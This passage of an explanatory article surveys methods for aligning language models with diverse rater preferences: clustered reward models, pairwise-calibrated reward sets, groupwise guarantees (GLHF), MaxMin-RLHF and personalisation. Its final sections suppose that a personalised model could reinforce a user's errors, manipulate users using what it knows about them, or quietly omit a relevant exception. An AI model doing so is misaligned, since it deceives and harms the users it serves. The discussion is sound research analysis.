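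*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) also fits separate reward models but doesn't combine them into one objective. Its method, preference-aware RLHF, clusters raters by the content and length of the responses they preferred, then fits a reward model to each cluster. Overall accuracy was 67.9%, compared with 46.9% for a single reward model, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

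These figures come from 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters, in three groups of 20 that preferred concise, detailed or technical responses, so the paper's "majority" isn't larger than its "minorities". The single reward model did worse than a coin flip, so it is a weak baseline. After the change, all three groups were served better, but the group that had been served best was now served worst. Its figure rose from 56.2% to 63.5%, while the other two rose from about 41% and 40% to 69% and 73%. Gopinadh and colleagues used simple logistic regressions as reward models and didn't train a language model with them.

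### A set of rewards that splits like the raters

Many datasets don't record which comparisons came from the same rater. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only the share of raters who prefer each response in a pair. The method fits a set of weighted reward models. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses x and y, the total weight of the models that rank x above y equals the share of people who prefer x. The error is the squared difference between that weight and that share, averaged over pairs.

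If 60% of raters prefer x to y, a single reward model that ranks x first puts all its weight on x, so its squared error is 0.4², or 0.16. Two reward models with opposite rankings, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, together have no error. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed for an error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. As in an opinion poll, if each of k reward models copies a randomly chosen rater, the expected error is at most 1/(4k), so 25 models are enough for an error of 0.01, or a typical miss of 10 percentage points.

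Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally intractable in general, so the method builds an approximate one by adding one model at a time. The first model learns from the raters' shares. If it ranks x above y in the 60–40 pair, it overstates support for x by 40 points. The second model learns from that error, so it tends to rank y first. After adding each model, the method recalculates all the weights.

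Halpern and colleagues tested this on four datasets with several judgements per pair, one of which used model-generated scores instead of human judgements. On new prompts, sets of two to four reward models had a lower error than any single reward model could achieve by ranking responses, and the gains levelled off at about six models. This comparison ignores the size of the score gap, from which a single Bradley-Terry model can predict a 60–40 split. But a set also lets a developer train a separate language model on each reward, so amplification within one language model doesn't remove the view that another represents.

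The developer can then show users responses from all the models, merge those responses into one answer, pick the model that fits a user's stated preferences, or choose a model at random in proportion to the weights. Random choice preserves minority views across many conversations, but, like preference matching, it often gives an individual user a response meant for somebody else.

The reward models don't necessarily correspond to real groups. Suppose half the raters prefer short responses and half prefer formal ones. The shares are the same whether or not the two halves are the same raters, so a reward model could combine preferences that no rater holds together. Halpern and colleagues accept this, since many different populations would produce the same shares.

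### Guarantees for each named group

A chatbot with user accounts often has information about the person asking, so it can respond differently to different people. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use this information to extend the distortion guarantee of Nash learning, which covers only the average over all users. Their method, GLHF, gives the same guarantee to every group on a list at once. With β = 5, each group eventually gets at least 40% of the highest average utility that any fixed mix of responses could give it. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response and the KL limit allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

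The difficulty is that groups overlap. A young parent belongs to two groups but gets only one response. Training a separate model for every combination would solve this, but 20 groups can produce over a million combinations. GLHF instead works as follows:

1. Give each group its own mix of responses and a weight.
2. When a user arrives, combine the mixes of all that user's groups according to their weights.
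3. Show the user two responses and record which one they prefer.
4. Use the choice to update the mix and weight of every group the user belongs to.
5. After training, average the combined mixes from all rounds, so that the response depends only on a user's group memberships.

The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. Guarantees for small groups can therefore be very loose. With four responses to a single prompt, six groups and a million comparisons, the bound for a group with 1% of users still allows some alternative to win about 74% of comparisons within that group. This assumes no KL limit and 95% confidence. The method may do much better in practice.

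Brodkey and colleagues tested it with ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The groups were everyone and five overlapping groups, defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They simulated one comparison per person and used the ratings of other people to measure utility. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing 16 different personas. The average distortion for the worst-served group was:

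| Method | Coffee | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without group information | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every response | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Choosing a coffee at random served the worst-off group almost as well as GLHF, and better than either method that ignored groups. In the second test, random choice did badly partly because two of the six explanations were wrong. Brodkey and colleagues picked the groups, including some with unusual preferences, after looking at part of the data, so the advantage may be smaller for other groups. The tests also involved only a handful of fixed options, not a language model writing its own responses.

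### Personalised models

Personalisation adapts the model to each user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes several ways to do this. The simplest puts a user's stated preferences and past conversations into the prompt. Others train a small set of extra parameters for each user, or split the reward into a shared part and a user-specific part.

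Gârbacea argues that personalisation benefits people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off, since one user can get short technical answers and another long informal ones. The paper cites gains of 15% to 30% over models without personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text. The computing requirements may also be manageable, because one existing system can serve thousands of sets of extra parameters on a single graphics processor. Personalisation remains difficult for new users, because the model has little information about their preferences until they have used it for a while.

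### What each approach protects

The methods differ in what they need to know about people and in what they try to protect:

| Method | What the developer needs to know | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Preference matching | Nothing about individual raters | A proportional share for each response |
| Pairwise-calibrated rewards | Several judgements of each pair | A proportional share for each view |
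| MaxMin-RLHF | Which comparisons share a rater, and the number of groups | The worst-off group |
| SharedRep-RLHF | Each rater's group | The worst-off group, even with little data |
| Preference-aware RLHF | Which comparisons share a rater | A separate reward for each inferred group |
| GLHF | Group membership in training and in use | Every named group |
| Personalisation | Each user's preferences or history | Each user |

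These goals can lead to quite different results. Take the earlier population in which 60% of people value x at 0.6 and y at 0.3, while the other 40% value x at 0.1 and y at 0.9. If a developer could meet each goal exactly, with everyone's utilities on a common scale and no KL limit, people would get:

| Goal | How often the model gives x | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
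| Follow the majority | Always | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Highest average from one model | Never | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Proportional share | 60% | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 55% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Separate responses | Always for the majority, never for the minority | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Knowing who is asking helps more here than any rule for choosing a single shared response. But a model can't always give different people different responses, for example when it writes a public notice or sets a policy that applies to everyone.

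### Who counts as a group?

Most of these methods require sorting people into groups, and the obvious categories may be the wrong ones. Halpern and colleagues point out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that very narrow groups may supply too little data. In the earlier example about grief and religion, a group made up of members of the religious community would leave out most of the people who wanted a chatbot to mention faith.

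Developers can infer groups from people's choices instead, but then they usually have to decide how many to look for. In the test of preference-aware RLHF, the inferred clusters only partly matched the true groups, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) requires neither group labels nor a fixed number of groups. It searches for a varied set of reward models in which none can fit some people's comparisons better without fitting other people's worse. As with calibrated rewards, the developer still has to decide which model to use for which user.

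### Can a tiny group dictate the result?

The MaxMin-RLHF objective does not take group size into account. Suppose response x has a utility of 0.9 for 99% of people and 0.3 for the remaining 1%, while y has a utility of 0.4 for everyone. Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy always gives y. Compared with always giving x, this raises the small group's utility by 0.1 but lowers the average from 0.89 to 0.40.

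Someone who holds that the worst-off should always come first would accept this, but many people wouldn't. In practice, a developer who looks for only two or three groups probably wouldn't give such a small one its own reward model, which would prevent the extreme result but leave the group unprotected. Guaranteeing each group a minimum is less drastic, since a floor of 0.3 would allow x in this example. If the system knows a user's group, it can also give y to the 1% and x to everyone else.

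### Harmful and false minority views

A rule that protects every group also protects groups whose preferences would harm others. If some raters want instructions for making weapons, they will be the worst-off group under any safe model, and MaxMin-RLHF will push the model towards their preferences.

Halpern and colleagues address this by removing reward models that disagree unusually often with the population. They prove that extreme outliers can have only limited weight in a well-calibrated set, so removing them does limited harm to calibration. The guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. In MultiPref, an average of 63% of a pair's raters agree with its majority, so even the best reward model must disagree with at least 37% of judgements. Under the theorem, a model is an outlier only if its disagreement rate is more than twice the lowest possible rate, which here means above 74%. At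 that threshold, outliers could have all the weight. The test also measures how unusual a view is, not how harmful it is, so it could remove a model that reflects a harmless minority taste and keep one that reflects a popular falsehood.

Gârbacea proposes limiting personalization according to its consequences. Tone, format and level of detail can vary between users, while factual accuracy and protection against harm to other people stay the same for everyone. Value-laden topics fall in between and call for extra safeguards. Developers could apply the same limit to groups by keeping fixed safety rules outside the objective that balances the groups' preferences. Someone still has to decide what counts as harmful, which Gârbacea suggests doing through open deliberation that people can challenge.

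### Can personalisation reinforce a user's mistakes?

A user who is wrong about a legal deadline may prefer responses that agree with the mistake, and a model that learns from those choices could become more likely to repeat it. Gârbacea acknowledges this kind of risk, and also that a model could use what it knows about a user to manipulate them or keep them from reconsidering their values. The proposed safeguards include letting users inspect and reset what the model has learned about them, and showing them views that challenge their own.

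Gârbacea also argues that a single model for everyone risks the opposite problem, making people's opinions more alike. She cites a 2026 study in which extensive use of language models was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. This supports the concern about uniformity, but it doesn't show that personalised models would avoid reinforcing errors, and Gârbacea doesn't test the proposed safeguards.

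Keeping facts fixed while personalising style is also difficult. A user who dislikes caveats might get an answer in which every sentence is true but the one exception that applies to their case is missing. The user's choices don't show whether they preferred a response because it was brief or because it confirmed what they already believed. A developer who wants to personalise only the style therefore needs to check separately for inaccuracies and omissions.
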